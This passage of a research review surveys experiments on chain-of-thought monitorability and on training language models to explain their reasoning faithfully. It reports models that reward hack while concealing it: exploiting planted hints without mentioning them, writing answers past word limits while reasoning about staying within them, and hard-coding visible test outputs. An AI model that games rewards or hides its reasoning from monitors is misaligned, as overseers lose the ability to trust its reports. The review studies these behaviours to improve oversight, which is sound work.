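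They trained two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, for 800 steps on different kinds of data, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The "instructions" data consisted of requests with requirements that a program can check. These are the average gains in the monitorability score:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
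|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instructions only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column somewhat overstates the early gains because it uses the best checkpoint in each run, which random variation inflates. A gain of 0.06 for science may mean very little. In fact, science training made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. Only the most varied mixture still gained much after step 300. Every run had the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain that mixture's advantage.

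Leaving instruction data out of the mixture lowered the best score from 0.63 to 0.54 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.50 to 0.42 for the smaller model. Xiong and colleagues also trained models for 600 steps on everything else and then 600 steps on instructions. These models had the highest scores, 0.64 and 0.57, but they had trained for 50% longer than the others. How well a model followed instructions did not predict its monitorability, so the benefit seems to come from the training rather than the skill.

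Monitorability was not consistently related to task performance. Across checkpoints of the smaller model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other domains. Training only on instructions made this model much easier to monitor but substantially lowered its task scores. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative in mathematics and positive in code. These mixed correlations are evidence against a direct conflict between accuracy and faithful reasoning, which should have made the correlations negative throughout.

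It is less clear whether the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the weight a transformer gives to earlier text, between the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The more monitorable checkpoints attended more to the prompt, and their answers attended less to the reasoning. A model that attends closely to the prompt may simply mention more of what is in it, including hints, and the researchers warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. They also ran a test without hints, changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results agreed well with the main score on most tasks, but for the smaller model they diverged on general questions.

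Two more comparisons, both on mathematics with the smaller model, show that the same reward can have different effects. Raising the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved task performance but lowered the average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. In the other comparison, the score was 0.21 after training only on problems the model usually failed and 0.39 after training on problems it usually solved. Task performance was also much lower after training on the hard problems, probably because the model rarely found a correct answer to learn from.

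Models were also less monitorable when the test questions were harder, and Anthropic found that models were less likely to attribute their answers to hints on harder questions. A planted hint removes the need for written reasoning steps, so these results don't necessarily contradict the argument that hard problems force a model to rely on those steps. A model that can't solve a problem has more to gain from copying the hint, and the reward doesn't require it to admit that it did.

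### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

All the rewards discussed so far were meant to favour correct answers. But a reward often favours something slightly different from what its designers want, and a model may learn to exploit the difference. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic produced an extreme case by training models on questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarding that answer. The models learned to exploit the hint on over 99% of the questions, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote long justifications for the wrong option.

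Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, removed the hint, so the prompt gave no clue to what the reward favoured. They trained two copies each of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano on the same prompts, one copy with a reward that matched the request and one with a flawed reward. A monitor then read the models' reasoning and judged whether they were pursuing the stated task. The table gives averages over the three models. The last column uses a score similar to Xiong and colleagues', with a correction for hacking that would have happened anyway.

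| What the prompt asks for | What the flawed reward favours | Hacking, correct reward | Hacking, flawed reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| A comparison of two answers that people liked equally | The answer from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| A working program | Passing some tests but failing at least one | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

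The monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that hacked the reward. On the first task, models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the limit but wrote answers up to three times too long. On the programming task, some runs of the gpt-oss models reduced their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped a little on these two tasks but not on the comparison task, because the reasoning hardly ever mentioned that the model preferred Gemini.

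The contradiction between prompt and reward isn't the whole cause. When Yan and Hewitt deleted the word limit from the prompt, so that a long answer no longer broke any instruction, the average score fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. The score rose for gpt-oss-120b because its reasoning listed many topics to cover, so the monitor could guess that a long answer would follow.

Reasoning can also shape an output without revealing the aim behind it. Yan and Hewitt gave the hacking models' reasoning to the original, untrained models and had them write the answers. On the word-limit task, the untrained models exceeded the limit about as often with this reasoning as with reasoning that openly stated the aim. Such reasoning would pass a test of whether it influences the answer, but a reader would not learn from it what the model was going to do.

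The proposed remedy is to tell the model what it is being rewarded for. After a first round of training, another language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and describes what the reward seems to favour. Training then starts again from the original model. The model generates half its responses from prompts that include the description, but learns to produce those responses without it. After this training, the monitor caught 85% of the hacking outputs, and the reasoning contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Hacking fell only from 87% to 79% on average. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, especially on the comparison task.

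### Which features of training go with the loss

The evidence is strongest for flawed rewards. Yan and Hewitt's paired models had the same starting point and the same prompts, so the difference in their behaviour must come from the reward. However, they found that monitorability stays low as hacking spreads, rather than falling from a high level. Their hacking models also got worse at the task as stated, so a flawed reward can both lower real task performance and make the reasoning misleading.

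Training on narrow data more often limits an improvement than causes a loss. Mathematics training made Xiong and colleagues' two models easier to monitor, though the gain later partly reversed. Only science training clearly did harm in some subjects. Both models are small, and it is unknown whether variety in the training data matters as much for a large one.

Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning plausibly harms a model's reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker because Lobo and colleagues' training runs also differed in subject, dataset size and learning rate. This is still the easiest risk for a developer to avoid, either by including worked steps in the training data or by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original when both are allowed to reason.

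Zhao and colleagues' training had none of these faults in an obvious form. The model wrote out its reasoning, the reward was for correct answers, and a broader mixture did not prevent the drift. But the model could answer the questions just as well without reasoning, and the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Under those conditions, accuracy and faithfulness can diverge even when a model could have both. The agreement reward made the reasoning faithful again, as long as the training data offered no easy way to copy.

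## Experiments that train on examples of faithful explanations

Rewarding only correct answers does not directly reward faithful reasoning. Fine-tuning a model on examples of faithful explanations is more direct, but there are no ready-made examples. A doctor can write the right diagnosis for a training question and the medical reasons for it, but not the reasons a particular model chose that diagnosis. Training on the doctor's reasons would teach the model to give sound medical explanations, whether or not they describe how it reached its answer.

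Researchers build the training examples from the model's own behaviour. They can keep the explanations that pass a faithfulness test, test which part of the input mattered, or plant a hint so that they know one cause of the answer in advance. None of these methods recovers the full explanation of an answer.

### Selecting reasoning that passes a test

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried the first method with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote out its reasoning on training questions from AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA. The researchers scored each response with a version of the early-answering test that tracks the probability of the final answer as the reasoning gets longer. They then fine-tuned the model on one of four selections:

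- Deterministic uniform: one response per question, with no random sampling, and no selection by score.
- Deterministic faithful: only the highest-scoring share of those responses.
- Stochastic uniform: ten randomly sampled responses per question, of which they kept the highest-scoring one.
- Stochastic faithful: only the highest-scoring share of those best responses.

They repeated each selection using only responses with correct answers. For comparison, they trained on correct answers without reasoning. Each cell below gives accuracy, then faithfulness, both multiplied by 100.

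| Training examples | GPT-3.5, LogiQA | GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | Llama, LogiQA | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47 / 40 | 64 / 30 | 38 / 41 | 56 / 23 |
| Correct answers, no reasoning | 38 / 38 | 83 / 35 | 44 / 65 | 75 / 23 |
| Deterministic uniform | 46 / 49 | 65 / 29 | 42 / 48 | 51 / 27 |
| Deterministic faithful | 43 / 51 | 63 / 32 | 45 / 44 | 55 / 31 |
| Stochastic uniform | 45 / 48 | 61 / 36 | 43 / 45 | 53 / 28 |
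| Stochastic faithful | 45 / 51 | 62 / 35 | 40 / 44 | 50 / 27 |
| Stochastic faithful, correct only | 49 / 48 | 63 / 34 | 39 / 44 | 61 / 27 |

Ley and colleagues report, citing Llama's results, that training for faithfulness on TruthfulQA lowered accuracy by about 20%. The loss is that large only when compared with the model trained on correct answers, which scored 75%. The original Llama model scored 56%, and after training for faithfulness it scored between 50% and 61% across all eight selections of training examples. GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern. The selected reasoning came from the models themselves and often ended in a wrong answer, so it could hardly teach them facts they lacked. The training mostly missed a possible gain in accuracy rather than destroying an ability, although a developer who has the correct answers would still consider that a drawback.

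GPT-3.5 showed the clearest gain in faithfulness, from 40 to 51 on LogiQA. Training on all of the model's own responses, without selecting the faithful ones, raised the score to 49, so most of the gain did not depend on that selection. Llama's highest faithfulness score on LogiQA, 65, came from training on answers without reasoning. Lobo and colleagues generally found that this kind of training had the opposite effect, so something other than the faithfulness of the examples may affect this score.

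Using only correct responses gave a better balance between accuracy and faithfulness in some cases. With the stochastic faithful selection, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than the original model on accuracy on LogiQA and eight points higher on faithfulness. On AQuA, using only correct responses raised Llama's accuracy by 7 to 11 points in three of the four selections, while faithfulness changed by between −5 and +1 points. However, the paper gives an uncertainty of about five points for most accuracy figures, consistent with a test of roughly 100 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

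Ley and colleagues also put selected examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-4's faithfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 4 to as much as 11, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 82%. They then identified the attention heads in Llama whose activity best predicted faithful reasoning and shifted that activity as the model answered. This improved faithfulness marginally at most and lowered accuracy. They concluded that none of the three approaches reliably makes reasoning faithful.

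### Building explanations by erasing words

Doi and colleagues worked with much simpler explanations, which they could construct instead of selecting. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-tuned form of Llama 2, on three classification tasks. The tasks were to decide whether a social media post is positive or negative (Sentiment140), whether one sentence implies another (SNLI), and which of four topics a news headline belongs to (AGNews).

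For each text x, they took the label ŷ that the model predicted. They then blanked out one word w at a time and measured how far the probability of that label fell:

influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early". If blanking out "hate" lowers this to 0.40 and blanking out "early" lowers it to 0.93, their influences are 0.55 and 0.02. "Hate" is the most influential word, so each of the three styles of explanation uses it: an attribution identifies it, a redaction blanks it out, and a counterfactual replaces it with a word the model generates, meant to reverse the label.

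Doi and colleagues call these explanations pseudo-faithful because nobody has access to truly faithful ones, and these are only more likely to pass a faithfulness test. They trained separate models on 50,000 such explanations for each style and task, with replay to limit forgetting. Each example included the model's own predicted label, but the loss covered only the explanation, so the training did not directly teach classification. They also trained other copies on the correct labels without explanations.

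The test comes from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which found that the most faithful style of explanation varied from model to model. An explanation passes if the edit it suggests changes the label. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed before and after training.

| Model and task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
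|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Sentiment140 | 12.0 → 30.0 | 10.2 → 27.1 | 17.3 → 24.1 |
| 7B, SNLI | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 7.6 → 17.0 |
| 7B, AGNews | 24.8 → 19.9 | 23.7 → 32.3 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13B, Sentiment140 | 14.0 → 25.5 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 59.5 |
| 13B, SNLI | 17.7 → 29.9 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 24.3 → 19.2 |
| 13B, AGNews | 18.5 → 28.1 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 cases. The researchers discarded explanations that broke the required format. This affected the attribution results least, so they are the most reliable. The untrained models named a single word in the required format for at least 4,200 of about 5,000 texts. But the untrained 13B model produced only 1,072 valid counterfactuals on Sentiment140, compared with 4,516 after training, so its scores before and after training are based on largely different sets of posts.

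Training on correct labels raised classification accuracy to about 90% but lowered faithfulness in 12 of 18 cases, including all six on AGNews. Training for accuracy may harm faithfulness, but the drop could also occur because the trained models are more confident in their labels. A more confident model may keep its label when any one word is removed, so even the best one-word explanation would fail more often. Recalculating the most influential words for the trained models would show how much the highest possible score had changed.

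### Transfer to other tasks and styles

Training on attributions also improved faithfulness on tasks outside the training data. After the 13B model trained on attributions for Sentiment140, its faithfulness rose by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI and 4.4 on AGNews. Training directly on those tasks raised it by 12.2 and 9.6 points. Models trained on redactions or counterfactuals improved little on new tasks.

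The model's faithful explanations of sentiment most often included words such as "not", "hate" and "love", but those for news headlines included "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks", so the model had not simply memorised a list of emotional words. Training also improved longer explanations, raising the 7B model's attribution score on Sentiment140 from 21.6% to 45.1% when the prompt allowed any number of words. Longer lists of words make a change of label more likely, but the trained models also did better when the researchers compared lists of equal length.

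Doi and colleagues also report transfer between explanation styles. Models trained on Sentiment140 to name a word also gave more faithful redactions and counterfactuals. The evidence for redaction is weak, however, because the number of valid redactions fell from 1,291 to 175. Learning to reply with one word apparently made the model worse at rewriting a sentence, the kind of loss that the format account of forgetting predicts.

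### Classification accuracy after explanation training

Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in classification accuracy with any explanation style. Their own figures, given here as percentages, are hard to reconcile with that claim.

| Model and training | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no further training | 73.7 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| 7B, attribution | 80.4 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
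| 7B, redaction | 78.0 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 70.0 | 74.0 | 63.4 |
| 13B, no further training | 71.2 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| 13B, attribution | 78.8 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| 13B, redaction | 77.3 | 70.3 | 80.7 |
| 13B, counterfactual | 79.5 | 69.8 | 81.8 |

Doi and colleagues trained a separate 13B model for each task, so each column most probably shows models tested on the task they were trained on, though the table does not specify this. Attribution training lowered AGNews accuracy by 21.8 points in both models. With about 5,000 test headlines, sampling error is around one point, which is too small to explain the drop. Accuracy on SNLI fell in all six cases, while accuracy on Sentiment140 rose in five of six. The researchers wanted to confirm that the models could still classify well enough for the faithfulness test to make sense. All of the models stayed well above chance, but this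 is a much weaker claim than that their accuracy did not drop significantly.

If the columns do match the training tasks, the changes in accuracy and faithfulness have a correlation of about +0.5 across the 18 cases, so accuracy tended to hold up best where faithfulness improved most. A direct trade-off would make the correlation negative. For example, both measures fell for the 7B model trained on AGNews attributions and rose for the 13B model trained on Sentiment140 counterfactuals. The 18 cases are not independent, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, so the correlation is suggestive at best.

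Answer format may explain part of the AGNews loss. Attribution training teaches a model to reply with a single word from the headline, and the classification prompt also asks for a single word. A trained model might answer "Iraq" where the correct label is "World". Redaction training, which teaches the model to write out the whole headline, lowered AGNews accuracy by less than one point. But answer format would not explain why attribution training improved accuracy on Sentiment140. Reading the models' incorrect answers would show whether they named the wrong topic or no topic at all.

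### Teaching a model to admit that it followed a hint

Longer reasoning is harder to construct because each step should influence the next. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by planting hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. They call their method verbalization fine-tuning.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first answered MMLU questions with and without a hint. When the hint did not change the answer, the researchers paired the hinted question with the reasoning the model had written without the hint. When the model switched to the hinted option but its explanation did not give the hint as the reason, they had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the unhinted reasoning as little as possible so that it attributed the new answer to the hint. Counterfactual Simulation Training also rewrites reasoning,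 but it belongs with the reward-based methods.

One question was whether a federal court would strike down a state law against buying from companies that did business with Cuba. Without a hint, the model concluded that the law interfered with federal authority and chose C. The edited reasoning kept much of this analysis but ended by choosing B, and it gave an earlier indication that B was right as the reason. The experiment had shown that the hint changed the model's answer, but another model wrote the explanation of how it did so, so even these examples are only partly known to be faithful.

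Turpin and colleagues trained on two kinds of hint and tested on five others. They then applied RL with a deliberately flawed reward that favoured a wrong answer whenever the question hinted at it. They compared this approach with RL alone and with RL preceded by training the model to ignore hints. After RL, all three models followed the hints at least 99% of the time.

| Training before RL | Hint attribution before RL | Hint attribution after RL | Responses that followed a hint without admitting it, after RL | MMLU accuracy without hints, before RL | MMLU accuracy without hints, after RL |
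|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% | 73% | 65% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% | 71% | 60% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 70% | 63% |

Verbalization fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about three points, perhaps because many of its examples ended in wrong answers. RL with the flawed reward lowered it by eight points, even without this fine-tuning. Turpin and colleagues conclude that their method did not affect performance after RL, compared with RL alone. The remaining two-point gap could be chance on a test of 1,000 questions, but the result doesn't rule out a small loss in accuracy. The method made the model's reason for choosing wrong answers on hinted questions visible, but did not stop it from choosing them.

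The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks because, by the end of RL, the hint determined almost every answer to a hinted question. A model that always attributed its answers to the hint would therefore nearly always be right. A fairer measure averages how often the model credits the hint when it influenced the answer and how often it leaves the hint out when it didn't. Always crediting the hint would score 50% on this measure. The model scored 68% before RL and reached 77% during it, then fell to 57% as it came to credit the hint almost every time. Its explanations also became less informative. Most early explanations included the answer the model would have given without the hint, but later ones often mentioned only that there was a hint.

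The training carried over to hints that RL had not rewarded. In a second experiment, the researchers left three kinds of hint out of both stages. The model prepared with verbalization fine-tuning attributed its answers to these hints 74% of the time. It followed a hint without admitting it in 15% of its responses, compared with 63% for the model trained with RL alone. The omitted hints still resembled the ones in training, though, and always pointed directly at an answer.

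### Explanations of a changing model

An explanation built from a model's behaviour can become false during training, because training also changes that behaviour. For example, Doi and colleagues identified the influential words before training but tested the models after it, when their classifications had sometimes changed a great deal.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that models can tolerate some of this mismatch. Models trained to explain the predictions of a similar model often ended up explaining their own current behaviour better than the behaviour in the training examples. To find the limit, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with hints and regenerated the explanations at every training step. They made a set share of the explanations match the model's current behaviour and gave the rest a random alternative answer. The model's explanations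 fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour when at least 70% matched, but fitted neither when 60% or fewer did.

Guo and colleagues also used a penalty to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. In the experiment described in *Introspective Coupling*, behaviour stayed about equally close to the original at every level of agreement, so the collapse came from the quality of the explanations rather than from a larger change in the model. Such a penalty might also protect task performance, since it discourages the model from changing its answers while it learns to explain them. Doi and colleagues' results only partly fit the idea of outdated examples. After attribution training on AGNews, both of their models lost the same amount of accuracy, but faithfulness fell in the smaller model and rose in the larger one.

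Hints and single words cover few of the causes of model behaviour that matter in ordinary use. *Training models to predict and explain* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to discover causes instead of planting them. An AI agent looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts until it finds what produces the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma model kept misreading the range of a simple function. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error, which showed that the names had caused it.

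The researchers trained models on these findings in two ways. Models that learned to predict whether a particular edit would change their behaviour also got better at predicting the effect of hints, which the training data did not target. Models that learned to write open-ended explanations improved much less. Only the larger of the two models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, improved notably on hints, from 0.59 to 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5. Its explanations helped weaker models predict its behaviour but made stronger models' predictions worse.

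Even the successful training may not have taught the models to observe their own reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, when trained on data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did after the same training. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when the roles were reversed. The models had probably learned general patterns in how a particular model responds, which another model can learn just as well.

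## Experiments that reward faithful reasoning: what happens to accuracy

Examples of faithful explanations can go out of date, because training on them changes the model they describe. A reward avoids this problem by scoring the model's current explanations throughout training. But it needs an automatic test of faithfulness, and a model may learn to pass the test without explaining itself more faithfully. Designers also have to decide whether a wrong answer with faithful reasoning should receive any reward, and much of the effect on accuracy may depend on that choice.

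### Reasoning that other models can follow

Sivakumaran and colleagues reward a model when other models can follow its reasoning to the same answer. They call the method REMUL (Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners). The model in training, called the speaker, writes out its reasoning and answers a question. The researchers give the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning's lines to three listener models, which continue each piece to an answer without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns one point for each of the nine continuations that reaches its answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

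Earning this reward shows that the text leads a reader to the answer, but not that the speaker used the text to reach it. A speaker could earn it by announcing the answer in its first line, or by choosing whatever answer the listeners would reach anyway. The second strategy could lower accuracy. If two continuations would agree with the correct answer and seven with a common mistake, the mistake earns more reward.

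The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,250 questions from five kinds of BBH puzzle. They tested the models on four other sets: BBEH, a harder successor to BBH; ZebraLogicBench, which contains logic-grid puzzles; murder mysteries from MuSR; and FOLIO, which asks whether a conclusion follows from given premises. To measure hint attribution, they added the correct answer to the prompt as the user's opinion. The table gives averages over the four sets. The first row shows scores, and the other rows show changes from those scores in percentage points.

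| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hint attribution | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hint attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Matching reward only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| Correctness reward only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both rewards added together | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Matching reward, then supervised training on answers | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
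| Reward for hint attribution itself | −4.9 | +12.6 | −4.2 | +9.0 |

Rewarding only one of the two goals improved results on that goal and worsened them on the other. Averaged over both models, the correctness reward raised accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered hint attribution by 1.8 points. Training on the sum of the two rewards made both measures worse. During that training, the matching part of the reward rose slowly while the correctness part stayed flat, as expected from the competing-rewards argument.

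The weighting may have contributed to the stall. A correct answer earned three points, and each of the nine continuations that matched the model's answer added one, whether or not the answer was correct. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reached therefore earned nine points, while a correct answer that five of them reached earned eight. Sivakumaran and colleagues report results for only this weighting, and a larger bonus for correct answers might have worked better.

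REMUL trains for faithfulness and accuracy separately. After RL with the matching reward, it fine-tunes the model on correct answers with LoRA, calculating the loss only on the answer and not on the reasoning before it. This version improved on both original models in accuracy and hint attribution.

Among the trained models, higher accuracy still came with lower hint attribution. Qwen3 scored 48.1% on accuracy and 69.9% on hint attribution with the matching reward alone, 53.0% and 68.4% with the two-stage method, and 54.0% and 63.6% with the correctness reward alone. Phi-4's results follow the same order. Compared with the matching reward alone, the two-stage method raised Qwen3's accuracy by about five points and lowered its hint attribution by 1.5. The original models were inside the frontier described earlier, so there was room to improve both measures. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not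 test the supervised stage on its own, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain depends on the RL before it.

### How strong the evidence for REMUL is

Most of the statistical evidence comes from ZebraLogicBench, which has 3,259 questions, so the standard error of an accuracy score is about 0.8 points. Qwen3 lost 3.7 points on it with the matching reward alone and gained 3.1 with the two-stage method, so both changes are probably real. BBEH has only 120 questions, so at about 30% accuracy its standard error is about four points, larger than most of the differences between methods.

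Hint attribution is less certain still, because it counts only the questions on which the hint changed the answer. On BBEH, Qwen3 acknowledged the hint in 34 of 60 such cases before training and 35 of 59 after the two-stage method. On FOLIO, the figures were 63 of 100 and 64 of 99. The researchers report gains of 2.6 and 1.6 percentage points, but each reflects only one more acknowledged hint. Hint attribution did rise on all four test sets for both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the eight results come from only two trained models.

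Two other tests support the gain. With the two-stage method, the average area over Qwen3's early-answering curve rose from 0.43 to 0.46. It should have fallen if the speaker had learned to announce its answer early. Qwen3's answers also became more sensitive to inserted mistakes. Its reasoning became slightly shorter on three of the four test sets and contained fewer reversals such as "Wait" or "Hold on".

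The results depended on how varied the listeners were. When the researchers used three copies of the speaker's own model as listeners, Qwen3 kept its accuracy on BBEH and ZebraLogicBench but lost most of its gain in hint attribution. With one randomly chosen listener at a time, Qwen3 was less accurate than the original model on both benchmarks.

Rewarding hint attribution directly raised Qwen3's hint score by 12.6 points, but this gain was misleading. The early-answering area fell from 0.43 to 0.39, and accuracy fell more than under any other method. After training, the model changed its answer when it saw a hint on 1,769 of 3,831 questions, up from 1,551. Since the score counts only changed answers, a model can raise it by giving way to the user more often and saying so. The two-stage model showed a weaker form of this tendency, with the share of answers it changed to match a hint rising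 from 38.6% to 41.8%. The scoring was also crude because it searched the reasoning for phrases such as "You think" or "Hint", which can show that the model mentioned the hint but not that it described the hint's influence correctly.

### Training on the test domain

REMUL's main results involve cross-domain fine-tuning, since none of the training questions came from the test sets. Sivakumaran and colleagues also trained Qwen3 with the two-stage method on 1,000 questions from FOLIO to see whether training on data closer to the test sets would help more.

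| Training data | FOLIO accuracy | Hint attribution | Early-answering area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.3% | 63.0% | 0.284 |
| Five kinds of BBH puzzle | 77.3% | 64.6% | 0.332 |
| FOLIO | 83.0% | 61.3% | 0.292 |

Training on FOLIO improved FOLIO accuracy by another 5.7 points but produced almost none of the gain in faithfulness. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that faithfulness benefits from varied training data. The larger early-answering area after BBH training supports this, but hint attribution was measured on about 100 cases, so a difference of 3.3 points could easily be chance. The two datasets also differ in ways other than variety. The researchers report the FOLIO-trained model's results only on FOLIO, so it is unknown whether the narrower training lowered accuracy or faithfulness elsewhere.

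### Reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn simulatability into a training signal. Their main experiments use planted cues, such as a professor's opinion or a hidden comment that marks one option as correct. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, and the same question without it.
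2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the question without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. It makes up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely, and reasoning that led to wrong predictions less likely.

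One question describes a woman who ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and asks whether this was morally unacceptable. The user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no, though it would have answered yes without the user's remark. After training, it still answered no but disclosed the remark's influence. It wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

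The main score is the square root of Xiong and colleagues' monitorability score, with the simulator as the monitor. If the simulator catches 60% of real influences and correctly passes 90% of the other cases, the score is about 73 out of 100. On MMLU questions with cues, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 35 points. Explicitly describing the test in the prompt raised the score of another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, by only 11 points. Hase and Potts also compared their method with their own version of Turpin and colleagues' verbalization fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b. Hase and Potts' method raised the score by 27 points, and the verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5.

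Most of this benefit comes from the rewriting. Hase and Potts also tried RL without it, sampling eight responses per question and using the same test of faithfulness. RL took more than ten hours to reach a score of 78, while training with rewritten reasoning took two. On kinds of cue absent from training, the rewriting method scored 81 and RL about 67. RL also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 to 187 words, while the rewriting method barely changed its length.

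The improvement carried over well to new subjects. Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with cues and tested it on three datasets it had not trained on:

| Dataset | Monitor score before | Monitor score after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 24.7 | 71.8 |

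The score rose by 28 points on ETHICS, about as much as on MMLU, and by 35 and 47 points on the other two new datasets. Learning to report a cue apparently depends little on the subject of the question.

The gain in monitor score depends heavily on the kind of influence. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one, such as a label marking it incorrect. The model learned the training examples with negative cues perfectly, but this did not help it on new questions. Hase and Potts also trained models to make their answers predictable after more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. The original question doesn't indicate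 which detail will change, so the model's reasoning may not explain the relevant one.

The method usually lowered accuracy by only one or two points, even though Hase and Potts gave no reward for correct answers. They also separately trained gpt-oss-120b on ARC and tested it on 1,000 harder science and engineering questions on which reasoning helps considerably. Its accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%, while its monitor score on ARC rose from 61 to 84. A test of that size could miss a real loss of one point, but not a large loss.

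Two features of the method probably protect accuracy. The rewritten reasoning ends in the answer the model had already given, so the model isn't trained to answer differently. Hase and Potts also mix in the model's own responses to questions without cues, to keep those answers stable. This works like the self-generated replay that limits forgetting.

Accuracy scores can still miss some of the damage from training. The researchers had to use an untrained copy of the model as the rewriter because the trained one became worse at rewriting text. They also found that giving too much weight to the most informative examples could make the model follow cues more often, since it can only report a cue's influence if the cue has influenced it. Qwen3 similarly followed hints more often in the hint-attribution experiment.

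### Changing the update instead of the reward

A separate faithfulness reward isn't always necessary. Jia and colleagues keep an ordinary reward for correct answers but change how RL adjusts the weights. In the version described earlier, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. Another version stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the update is calculated, and a third disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, making it a less reliable source for the answer. All three should teach the model to pass information through its written reasoning.

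In the arithmetic experiment with a professor's guess, a model trained with standard RL increasingly copied wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. Altering the RL updates made the model mention the guess much more often. One alteration, updating only from the reasoning, also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong. Overall accuracy stayed near 75% for standard RL and most of the alternatives, about what a model would score by copying the guess.

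The researchers then trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, to repair faulty programs, rewarding it for passing tests it could see. Under every method, the model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Many of its programs looked up the expected output for each visible test. The reasoning-only update exposed this shortcut because the lookup table usually appeared in the reasoning too, whereas with standard RL the reasoning described an ordinary bug fix.

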